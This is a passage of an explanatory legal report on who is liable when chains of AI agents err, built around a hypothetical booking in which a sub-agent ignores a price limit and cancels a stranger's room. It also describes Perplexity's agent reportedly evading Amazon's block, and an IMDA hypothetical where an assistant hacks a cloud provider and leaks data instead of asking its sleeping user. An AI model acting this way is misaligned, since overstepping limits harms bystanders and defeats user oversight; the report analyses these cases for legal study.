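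Northway might also try to avoid responsibility through its terms. A clause saying that it is nobody's legal agent won't help if its dealings with her show otherwise. But section 3.15 covers only work that the legal agent agreed to do, and the terms are evidence of what Northway agreed to. A website that only introduces travellers to booking services has a good argument that it never agreed to book anything. Northway's argument is weaker because its assistant accepted the task, the limit and the passport.

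A more effective clause might authorise Northway to appoint other firms on Maya's behalf. Northway could then argue that it had acted like the shop manager and that Sela was Maya's co-agent. If a court accepted this, Maya would lose most of the protection that section 3.15 gives her because of a sentence she probably never read.

### Employees and independent contractors

Section 3.15 covers what Northway owes Maya. Other rules decide whether a firm is liable to people outside the relationship, such as the stranger whose booking Sela cancelled. Whoever commits a wrong is always liable for it, as H2O's casebook summary *Tort Liability* (2025) points out, but someone else may be liable as well.

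Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, meaning while doing assigned work or acting under the employer's control. If a clerk at Sela cancels the stranger's room to give it to Maya, Sela is liable. The rule doesn't cover a clerk who cancels the room to get a cheap one for their own holiday, because that serves no purpose of Sela's.

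For this purpose, a legal agent counts as an employee if the principal directs how the agent does the work, or is entitled to. Northway tells Sela which room Maya wants and what she will pay. Sela decides how to search, which model to use and what its sub-agent may cancel. That makes Sela look like an independent contractor, and a firm that hires a contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's wrongs. The firm can still be liable if it chooses or supervises the contractor carelessly. H2O gives the example of someone hiring a pizza driver who they know always drives blindfolded.

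A contractor can also be a legal agent. A lawyer, for example, can bind a client to a settlement, but the client isn't liable if the lawyer hits a cyclist on the way to court. Similarly, Northway could owe Maya €1,400 for Sela's overspending and owe the stranger nothing. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026) lends some support to this result, because under it a legal agent is not responsible to third persons for a sub-agent it lawfully appointed.

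The contractor rule gives Northway a questionable incentive to hire Sela instead of running the booking sub-agent itself. Northway couldn't call its own software a contractor, but by hiring Sela it may avoid liability to strangers. The less it controls how Sela works, the safer its position. Only the duty to choose and supervise Sela carefully counters this incentive.

The table assumes that Northway passed on the limit and Sela ignored it.

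| Sela's position | Does Northway owe Maya for the overspending? | Does Sela owe Maya a legal agent's duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Northway appointed it with authority | Yes | Yes, under the Restatement |
| Northway appointed it without authority | Yes, for whatever the hotel doesn't refund | No |
| Maya chose it herself | Only if Northway was also at fault | Yes |
| It is a contractor that books on Maya's behalf | Yes, if Northway appointed it | Yes |
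| It is a contractor that sells rooms on its own account | Only if Northway promised to keep to the limit or chose Sela carelessly | No |
| Northway's terms deny any agency | Yes, if the facts show that it agreed to book for her | Only if Sela agreed to act for her |

### Following liability through several AI agents

Srinivasan observes that in recent work on agency law and AI, scholars still assume one principal directing one agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider systems with several agents. They combine US law with principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies what goes wrong when people delegate to someone whose knowledge, effort and interests they can't fully observe.

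In their analysis, a person who picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. They think negligent supervision is the more likely claim once that agent picks other agents. The law requires more supervision when the risk is higher, so they write that an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday. That comparison favors Northway, although a travel assistant that shares passport scans is riskier than their holiday example suggests.

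Adding agents creates new problems. The person giving the task may deal only with the lead agent, which makes the sub-agents harder to control and the person easier to manipulate. One agent's confusion can spread to later agents, and agents can work together against an outsider. Each extra agent also brings monitoring costs and more exposure to liability, so Gabison and Xian argue that it should add enough value to justify both.

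They object to placing liability only on the "orchestrator", or lead agent, because this gives nobody a reason to improve the sub-agents. The objection is weaker when different firms run the agents and the first firm can recover what it pays from the second. If Northway pays Maya and recovers the money from Sela, Sela has a reason to fix its software. The objection applies again when Sela is bankrupt or Northway can't find it.

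In one of Gabison and Xian's hypothetical cases, a customer hires ABC Corp. to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. ABC's software engages Delivery Express for the flight and Drone Delivery for the last stretch, with no human involved in the decisions. The drone malfunctions and drops the package on a pedestrian, who sues all four parties. Gabison and Xian leave the outcome open.

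Under the rules above, Drone Delivery faces the greatest risk of liability. ABC would be liable if it controlled how Drone Delivery flew or chose the company carelessly. The claim against Delivery Express looks weak, because ABC hired the two carriers separately and neither appointed the other. The claim against the customer, who only ordered a delivery, looks weakest.

Gabison and Xian also analyse *Mata v Avianca*, in which lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court punished the lawyers and their firm in 2023, while OpenAI bore no responsibility. Gabison and Xian describe ChatGPT as a subagent, but under the Restatement it was a tool that the lawyers used. The decision is also weak evidence about whether a developer can owe damages, because the court was enforcing the lawyers' own duty to be truthful.

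The paper's main limitation for Maya's purposes is that it assumes the principal has enough control over its agents to be liable for what they do. That assumption is reasonable for sub-agents inside one company's system but doubtful for a firm like Sela, and the parties would dispute the question of control in court.

Arden has not come up so far because it never agreed to act for Maya. *AI Agents are not ready* explains that the law treats each link as a pair of one principal and one agent, whereas model trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Agency law can follow a task from Maya to Northway to Sela, but it doesn't reach a developer whose training made the assistant careless with limits.

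### Take full liability, or stop and ask

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose adding a decision point to long delegation chains. They worry that AI agents carry out any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next. The user can't realistically audit a sub-agent several links away.

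Their starting point resembles section 3.15. If A hires B and B hires C, B has to check C's work and answer to A for it, and can then seek recourse from C. B also gives A a signed record of the check.

For long chains, they propose "liability firebreaks", points set by contract at which an agent must either accept "full, non-transitive liability" for everything further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or making a financial trade.

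Software has no money, so the firm behind the agent would have to accept the liability. No sensible firm would let its software decide freely mid-task whether to do so. Firms would presumably set rules in advance, such as letting the agent accept liability for bookings up to €500 and requiring it to stop above that.

Suppose the chain has four links. Maya instructs Northway, whose assistant hires a sub-agent from Sela. Sela's sub-agent hires one from Brill to negotiate with the hotel, and Brill's sub-agent hires one from Dace to pay. Everyone passes on the €1,000 limit correctly, but Dace's software pays €2,400. Dace has only €300, and the other firms can pay unless the table shows otherwise.

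| Arrangement | Approvals Maya gives after setting the task | Who pays Maya | Who bears the €1,400 in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firebreak, and each firm answers to the one before it | 0 | Northway | Dace €300, Brill €1,100 |
| Northway accepts full liability and gives up recourse | 0 | Northway | Northway €1,400 |
| Sela accepts full liability, which releases Northway, but Sela has only €200 | 0 | Sela, but only €200 | Sela €200, Maya €1,200 |
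| Every firm stops and asks before hiring the next | 3 | Depends on what her approvals meant | Possibly Maya |

Even without a firebreak, Maya gets her money, and most of the loss falls on Brill, which chose a firm that couldn't pay. But the firms need three further claims to move the loss down the chain, and some may cost more to pursue than they recover. A firebreak at Northway would end the matter sooner. It would also protect Maya if Northway could otherwise argue that Sela was a co-agent or an independent contractor.

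The second and third rows depend on what "non-transitive" means. If it rules out recourse, Dace has less reason to improve. If it means that a firebreak lower down releases the firms above, Maya could end up relying on a company with no money. The paper's general rule that agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors" weighs against releasing those firms. A contract that uses firebreaks should state whether recourse is available and whether the firms above remain liable.

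### Sub-agents that can't pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) defines a firm as "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully. Such a firm also has less reason to prevent harm. Suppose Dace makes a €1,400 mistake once in every 1,000 bookings, an average loss of €1.40 per booking. A check that prevents these mistakes for €1 per booking is worth adding. But Dace can never lose more than its €300, so the check saves it only 30 cents per booking. Unless Dace cares about its reputation, it will leave the check out.

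If Brill has to cover the remaining €1,100, its expected cost is €1.10 a booking. Brill would then gain by paying for the check itself or hiring a better firm. So making each firm answer for the next one can make up for a sub-agent's lack of money, if the firm just above it has enough. A chain of only small start-ups wouldn't have this protection. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes a similar situation among AI legal services, which often come from early-stage companies with limited funds and terms that restrict their liability.

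Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up money before they start work. In their sample bid, an agent offers to do a job for $5 and puts up a 50-cent bond. The figures only illustrate a data format, but a bond of that size would barely help Maya. A bond that covered her €1,400 would tie up 280 times Dace's fee.

Insurance would be cheaper for Dace, at roughly €1.40 a booking plus the insurer's costs. The insurer could charge less if Dace added the check. But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure against claims it could never pay, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a mandate is necessary. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that firms offering high-risk agents might have to show insurance or a bond before being certified.

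*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the delegating agent bear liability, as under a firebreak, but that the sub-agent also hold its own certificate for the level of task it receives. A chain is treated as only as reliable as its weakest member. This would stop a well-qualified agent from passing difficult work to an unqualified one, though a certificate of competence doesn't show that the firm can pay.

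*RAILS* (2026) relies on reputation. Both sides sign a new obligation at every hand-over, and an agent's record reflects its own work as well as whom it hired and on what terms. That could discourage Brill from hiring Dace again, but it wouldn't repay Maya.

### The cost of stopping

The alternative to accepting liability is to ask Maya for approval. She would get three requests in the four-link chain and could get 39 in the chain of 39 sub-agents described earlier. Approving all 39 for one hotel room would take her 13 minutes at 20 seconds each.

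Two studies already provide evidence of the alert fatigue that IMDA warned about. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners grew less careful over time and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. It suggests that their repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't tell them enough to make an informed choice.

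Tomašev and colleagues would reserve interruptions for important steps, as IMDA would, and for cases where the system is uncertain. In Maya's case, one well-placed interruption would be more useful than three at the hand-overs. She can't judge whether Brill is a good negotiator, but she can easily decide whether to approve a non-refundable €2,400 room that exceeds her limit. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest signed spending mandates, which would work like a capped payment credential but wouldn't protect her passport scan or the stranger's booking.

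Commercial products don't yet make this easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) evaluated five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent permission requests and an automatic AI reviewer that they may have little control over.

Asking Maya to approve Dace by name also creates a legal problem, because Northway could then say that she appointed Dace herself, making it a co-agent for which Northway doesn't answer. The safeguard meant to protect her would then leave her with the loss. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into a chain merely to absorb liability. The request should be worded so that her approval allows the hand-over but leaves Northway responsible.

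### Comparison with the first processor's liability

Under Article 28(4) of the GDPR, a processor stays fully liable to the controller when its sub-processor breaks data-protection obligations. Northway can't avoid this liability by showing that it chose Sela carefully or let Sela decide how to work, or by describing Sela as the controller's co-agent. The GDPR is stricter here than section 3.15, under which the outcome depends on what Northway agreed to do and for whom it appointed Sela.

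Section 3.15 covers much more of the task than Article 28(4) does. It makes Northway responsible for a missed spending limit as well as a leaked passport, and it protects a private customer like Maya, whereas Article 28(4) protects only the controller. It also doesn't require a written contract between the firms, which suits an appointment that software makes in seconds. Northway doesn't need Maya's written permission either, because a court may infer permission from custom or from the nature of the job. Inferred permission makes Northway's appointment of Sela easier to defend, but it also makes it easier for the hotel to hold Maya to a booking by a firm she had never heard of.

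A firebreak could combine the wider coverage of agency law with liability as firm as the GDPR's. But it exists only if the companies write it into their contracts, and Northway has little reason to accept liability that its current terms may let it avoid.

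## When can a firm in the chain claim to be only an intermediary?

Most of the firms in Maya's booking could also argue in their defence that they only carried, stored or listed something that somebody else supplied. Phone companies have long relied on this defence. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) contrasts phone companies, which aren't liable for what their callers say, with newspapers, which choose their words and are liable for them. Websites that publish their users' posts fall in between. US law has partly shielded them since 1996, and EU law since 2000.

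The law shields a site from liability for its users' posts because a site with millions of posts can't check each one, and if it were liable for all of them it would delete anything doubtful. The shield has conditions, and the victim can still claim from whoever wrote the post. This reasoning applies to an AI agent only if somebody other than the firm claiming the shield supplied the harmful material.

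### The EU's three shields

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, protects three kinds of service from liability for information that their users provide.

| Service | What it does | When the shield applies |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit (Article 4) | Transmits a user's information or gives access to a network | The service doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
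| Caching (Article 5) | Keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery | The service doesn't change the information, follows the usual rules on access and updating, and promptly removes its copy once it knows the original has gone |
| Hosting (Article 6) | Stores information at a user's request | The service doesn't know about illegal content or activity, or acts promptly once it does |

A host can also lose its protection from liability by becoming too actively involved in what it stores. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), L'Oréal complained about counterfeit and unauthorised goods on eBay. The Court of Justice held that eBay could store offers, set the terms and charge for its service without losing the protection. But the protection didn't cover offers that eBay had helped sellers to present or promote. Even a passive host would lose it by ignoring facts that would have made a careful business realise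 an offer was illegal.

The DSA also requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically (Article 16). A precise, reasoned report gives the host knowledge of the illegal content if a careful host could see the illegality without detailed legal analysis. Under Article 30, a marketplace where consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, contact details and payment account before the trader can sell there, and must try to check them. Under Article 8, governments can't make intermediaries monitor everything they carry or store.

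### Who created the content under Section 230?

In the United States, whether a firm can claim to be only an intermediary depends on who created the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so Section 230 does not protect a service for content it helped to develop.

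The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test in *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but not what users wrote in an open comments box.

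Section 230 is more generous than the DSA because it has no knowledge condition, so a site can usually leave a defamatory post up even after the victim complains. But it protects only against claims that treat the service as a publisher. In *HomeAway v Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city forbid HomeAway and Airbnb from taking bookings for unlicensed homes, because the rule concerned the bookings and not the listings. By the same reasoning, Section 230 would give little protection to a firm whose AI agent books a €2,400 room or cancels a stranger's booking, because neither Maya nor the stranger is complaining about anything the firm published.

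### Who is the author of an AI-written answer?

An AI-written answer looks more like publishing, and its developer can argue for protection under Section 230. The law expressly covers providers of software that picks, chooses, analyses or digests content, and a summary of several web pages is a kind of digest. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond those functions and has no protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

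Two American chatbot decisions from May 2025 didn't settle the point, because neither rested on Section 230. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech, but a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law, partly because OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make errors.

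In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich was more direct. On 28 May it ruled for two related publishing companies that had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results. When someone typed in one company's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview stated that the company was known for dubious practices, described the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms in the summary, and the first source listed didn't mention the publishers.

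Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, that users could check the links, and that it was therefore liable only after someone had told it about an obvious violation. The court disagreed and held that Google couldn't use the hosting shield in Article 6. It reasoned that the overview had its own wording, structure and assessment of the material, and included claims that weren't in the sources. Only Google controlled the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the linked pages without contacting their authors. The court also saw less need to protect the summaries than ordinary search results, because people can find their way around the internet without summaries.

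The court's reasoning about the victims matters most for AI agents. An ordinary post has an author to sue, but the publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to sue over a falsehood that took some investigation to expose.

The ruling was only an interim injunction, which under German law doesn't require proof of fault, and the court didn't award damages. The court also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains. It didn't need to decide this because the publishers had already complained by email and through Google's online form. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google is set to appeal.

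Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trade mark claim over AI Overviews that named sellers of cheaper "scent twins". SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that these summaries largely matched the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The Berlin court thought users would see them as search information, not as Google's own advertising. The legal question is narrower in trade mark law than in defamation, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. The law firm concludes that the further the output moves from its sources, the more likely the provider is to be treated as its author.

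An AI agent's decisions are further from any source than either set of summaries. For example, no hotel wrote that Maya wanted a €2,400 room. Schneier argues that companies should be liable for their AI as they are for their staff, because otherwise they could escape liability by replacing a human writer with software. He calculates that Google's overviews could produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This calculation assumes that every search produces a summary, but his argument about incentives holds even if the number is much lower.

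### Which firms in Maya's chain could claim a shield?

Arden would struggle to claim that it is only an intermediary, because its model produces the assistant's decisions and doesn't just store or carry them. It could argue that the content came from Maya's request and Northway's standing instructions. That argument is plausible when a model translates a document, but not when it drops a price limit while handing over a task. A website where developers upload models for others to download is in a better position, because it stores files that other people made and so can be a host.

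Northway could be a host for room descriptions that hotels upload, though it might lose the hosting shield by preferring partner hotels, as eBay could by promoting offers. But the descriptions didn't cause Maya's loss. Northway's assistant chose Sela and left out the limit, and neither act was storage of someone else's information. Under Article 6(3) of the DSA, a marketplace also loses the shield for consumer-law claims if an average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, was providing the service. Maya dealt only with Northway's assistant and had never heard of Sela.

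Whether a tool provider can claim to be only an intermediary depends on the complaint. Railway stored PocketOS's database, so the hosting shield could protect Railway from a claim over illegal content in it. The shield wouldn't protect Railway from a claim over the deletion, because Railway's system carried out the command that deleted the data. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect a payment service from a claim over sending €2,400 for Sela's sub-agent.

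A company that only relays messages between Northway's assistant and Sela's sub-agent fits Article 4 quite well, even though software wrote the messages. But it is no longer a mere conduit if it chooses the recipient by deciding which sub-agent gets the task, or if it changes the information, for example by shortening the message so that the €1,000 limit disappears. This would exclude many orchestration services, because their purpose is to decide where each task goes.

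The registry that listed Sela has the strongest claim to be only an intermediary. It stores a description that Sela wrote, so it looks like a host under the DSA, and Section 230 would protect it from liability for false statements in the listing. If the stranger sends the registry evidence that Sela's sub-agent cancels other people's bookings, the registry may have to remove the listing to keep its liability exemption under the DSA, because the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information relating to unlawful services. Under Section 230, it could probably leave the listing up.

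Registries will want to do more than list, though. Earlier proposals would have them check identities, set standard terms and admit only certified firms. Under Article 7 of the DSA, a host doesn't lose its liability protection merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. Article 7 doesn't cover a registry that recommends Sela as safe, because the recommendation is the registry's own statement. Promoting Sela also brings the registry closer to eBay's active role.

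The stranger would also need to find out who runs the sub-agent. Article 30's checks on traders would help, but they probably don't apply to the registry where Northway's assistant found Sela. They cover platforms that let consumers make contracts with traders, while the registry's visitors are programs working for companies, and Maya never goes there. Article 30 also generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, and a new registry could be that small.

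### When the hosting shield doesn't cover personal data

Prompt removal may not be enough to protect a host when the content includes personal data. In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site. It falsely said that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, as a host should, but other websites had already copied it.

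The Court of Justice held that the site's operator was a controller and couldn't rely on the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR. Before publication, the operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. It also had to take security measures against copying. The Court didn't consider these checks general monitoring, although a site can hardly find the sensitive advertisements without examining the others.

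Although *Russmedia* concerned the liability exemption for hosts in the E-Commerce Directive, the DSA's predecessor, the DSA also leaves data-protection law intact. The judgment changes little for a registry that lists only companies and their software, but it matters much more to a relay that decides to keep copies of the passport scans it carries. The GDPR would require that relay to justify keeping them, even if it deleted Maya's as soon as she complained.

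### Does a user's permission let an agent into a website?

Perplexity, an AI search company, has used a related defence in a dispute with Amazon. It argues that its users are the ones who visit Amazon's store and that it only gives them a tool. Its Comet browser runs on the user's computer and includes an assistant that can shop. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

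Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves and had told Perplexity not to use Comet's agent in its store. On 19 August 2025, Amazon introduced a technical barrier. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that evaded it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet concealed its identity, put customers' data at risk and made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add products to an existing delivery.

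Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorisation, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she extended a principle from *Power Ventures*, an earlier case involving Facebook, that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if the platform's users consent to it. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

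Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity's reading of the law. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a legal brief that warned Amazon's interpretation would discourage public-interest journalism and research. At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a report on Stockopedia.

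On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided for Perplexity and lifted the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers receive the screenshots and instruct the assistant, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers. The assistant itself doesn't count as accessing Amazon, because the CFAA applies to persons and the assistant is a tool. The court added that the CFAA is also a criminal law, so ambiguities count against liability, and that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

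The court decided who was accessing Amazon, not whether Amazon had to allow it, so the decision doesn't establish that a user can authorise an agent over a website's objection. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision as an improvement but expects Perplexity to face other claims. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept.

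The ruling could therefore move the dispute from Perplexity to its customers. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. He also expects courts to examine how much each provider does, because at some point the provider rather than the user is acting. He calls the line between the two undefined and currently invisible.

For now, the design of the software matters a lot. Suppose Northway's assistant runs on Northway's servers and logs in to a hotel website that forbids AI agents. Northway's computers would then contact the hotel's directly, so the August ruling would protect Northway much less than it protected Perplexity, even if Maya had asked both companies for the same thing. Wilson Sonsini advises firms to avoid such direct connections. A firm can do this by moving the agent into the customer's browser while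 still deciding what the agent does next.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling depended on how Comet connects to Amazon, so different evidence about that connection could also revive the hacking claim.

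Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to stop Muse from shopping there. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. So even where hacking law doesn't apply, a website owner can try to keep an agent out by technical means, whatever the user has permitted.

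### Should the user or the platform decide?

*Delegation Rights* considers the question the Ninth Circuit left open. It proposes a right for users to have software operate their accounts, as long as they can revoke the permission and the software does only what they could do themselves. The right wouldn't allow an agent to evade security checks or ignore limits on how often it can contact a site.

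The paper models a user, an agent provider and a platform that each invest before bargaining over the gains. It divides the gains by Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

Suppose an agent creates €90 of value on a platform, but its provider must first spend €40 adapting it. If the platform can block the agent, the user, provider and platform must all agree, so each gets €30. The provider would lose €10, so it wouldn't invest. If the user has a protected right to use the agent, the user and provider no longer need the platform's consent, so they get €45 each and the provider makes a €5 profit. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what economists call a hold-up problem, in which a platform that can shut out an agent after others have invested in it discourages them from investing at all.

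Giving users full control creates a different problem, because a provider that doesn't pay for the harm its agent causes to outsiders has less reason to prevent it. Dace was in a similar position, since it could never lose more than its €300. *Delegation Rights* therefore prefers certified delegation, under which a platform would have to admit agents that meet verifiable standards, such as clear user authorisation, records for auditors and limits on data collection, but could refuse the rest.

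The paper supports this with illustrative simulations, not data from real platforms. It also accepts that platform control may work better where privacy or harm to outsiders matters most. The result also depends on what the certificate covers. Sela's sub-agent could have had valid authorisation and perfect records and still cancelled the stranger's booking. The registration that Senator Warner's bill would require wouldn't have protected the stranger either.

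### Borrowing the duties without the immunity

The DSA's duties apply whether or not a service qualifies for immunity from liability, so lawmakers could adopt similar duties for AI agents without the immunity. A registry would have to verify who runs each agent, accept reports about harmful ones and act on them. Larger firms could face more duties, as they do under the DSA. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks they create and pay for independent audits, while the smallest firms are exempt from many duties.

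There is a good case for this. Immunity makes sense when the victim can claim from somebody else, but when an AI agent makes its own decision, there is often nobody else to claim from. The procedures, by contrast, would help the stranger find Sela and could get Sela's sub-agent removed before it cancelled another booking. They would help less with the first cancellation, because the stranger could report it only after losing the room.

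Small tool providers might object that they need more protection than this. A provider that charges AI agents one cent per currency conversion would have to sell 140,000 of them to earn the €1,400 that Maya overpaid. It may not know which agents use the converter or for what. If every failed booking could lead to a lawsuit, it might withdraw the tool and leave the market to large companies. Even a provider that wins its case has to pay for its defence, and Goldman warns that those costs will be high if courts must examine each service's role case by case.

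This argument supports shielding tools that only pass on other people's information, which Articles 4 to 6 can already do. It is less persuasive for a converter whose own faulty code gets the exchange rate wrong. Immunity would then leave Northway or Maya with a loss that the provider was best placed to prevent. Where liability requires fault, a provider that took reasonable care already has a defence, though it may have to go to court to prove it. A cap on what small providers owe would limit that risk while still giving them a reason to fix mistakes, and it needn't limit what Maya can claim from Northway.

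## Who pays when an agent harms an outsider?

The stranger whose room Sela's sub-agent cancelled never dealt with Northway, Sela or Arden. The stranger therefore has little basis for suing under agency law, data-protection law or the rules for intermediaries. To recover the €600 from any of the three firms, the stranger needs a claim that doesn't depend on an earlier relationship with that firm.

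The stranger had a contract with the hotel and never cancelled the booking. The hotel could reply that the cancellation looked genuine, or that its terms limit what it owes. If either defence works, the stranger has to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who may never have met. If neither works, the hotel pays and will want to recover the money from whoever's software cancelled the room. The claim will rest on negligence or on strict liability, which needs no proof of fault.

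### What the stranger has to prove in negligence

To be liable in negligence, Sela must have owed the stranger a duty of care. IMDA explains that courts in Singapore consider whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two sides were closely enough connected, and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. Anyone who sells booking software can foresee that it might disrupt other people's bookings. The connection is harder to show, because Sela had no dealings with the hotel's other guests. But its software selected this booking and cancelled it, which is a closer connection than most firms have with the public.

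The kind of loss also matters. The stranger lost €600 without any injury or property damage, which lawyers call pure economic loss. English courts usually refuse such claims in negligence unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Singapore's courts apply the same test to every kind of loss. French law has no general rule against these claims, so the stranger might recover the money in France but not in England.

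The next requirement is breach, which means falling below the standard of a reasonable firm in the same position. Sela could have made its sub-agent check that a booking belonged to its own customer before cancelling it. Northway could have looked into Sela before letting its assistant hire it.

The breach must also have caused the loss, and the loss must not be too remote. Northway's failure to pass on the €1,000 limit helped cause the loss, since a sub-agent given the limit would have had no reason to free a €2,400 room. But the obvious danger of leaving out a price limit is that the customer overpays, so a court could well decide that a stranger's cancelled holiday is too remote from that mistake.

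Arguing that the harm was too remote would help Sela less. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. IMDA's example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its deployer may not have foreseen theft, but could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses. Likewise, Sela could foresee that booking software might leave somebody without a room.

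### The assistant that hacked a cloud provider

IMDA's working group applied these rules to a hypothetical case. Company Y offers a personal assistant that can operate a web browser. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may do unexpected things and make users responsible for its actions. Alice lets the agent open an online document containing her name, phone number and card details, with a payment limit. A cloud provider, Z, stores the document. With each new task, Alice tells the agent to ask her before it handles anything sensitive or takes a high-impact step.

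One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent can't read the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data, even though Z has industry-standard security. The attack prolongs the outage and costs Z money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the hack a high-impact step and would normally have asked, but went ahead because Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

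The group started from what each party controls and listed what reasonable care might have meant that night.

| Party | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and telling other firms where it still fails |
| Tool provider (the browser software) | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful, though the tool itself worked correctly |
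| Company Y | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts, building in human approval, disclosing the remaining risks |
| Alice | Telling the agent when to ask, which she did, and perhaps watching it work |
| Cloud provider Z | Normal security, and perhaps barriers aimed at AI agents |
| People whose data leaked | Probably nothing, since they controlled only where they kept their documents |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". It doubted that such a user must watch a general-purpose agent constantly, which would be a heavy burden. What Z should have done depends partly on whether it knew that AI agents were using its service. If Z's security had been poor, a court could have reduced its compensation, and Z might have owed money to its own customers.

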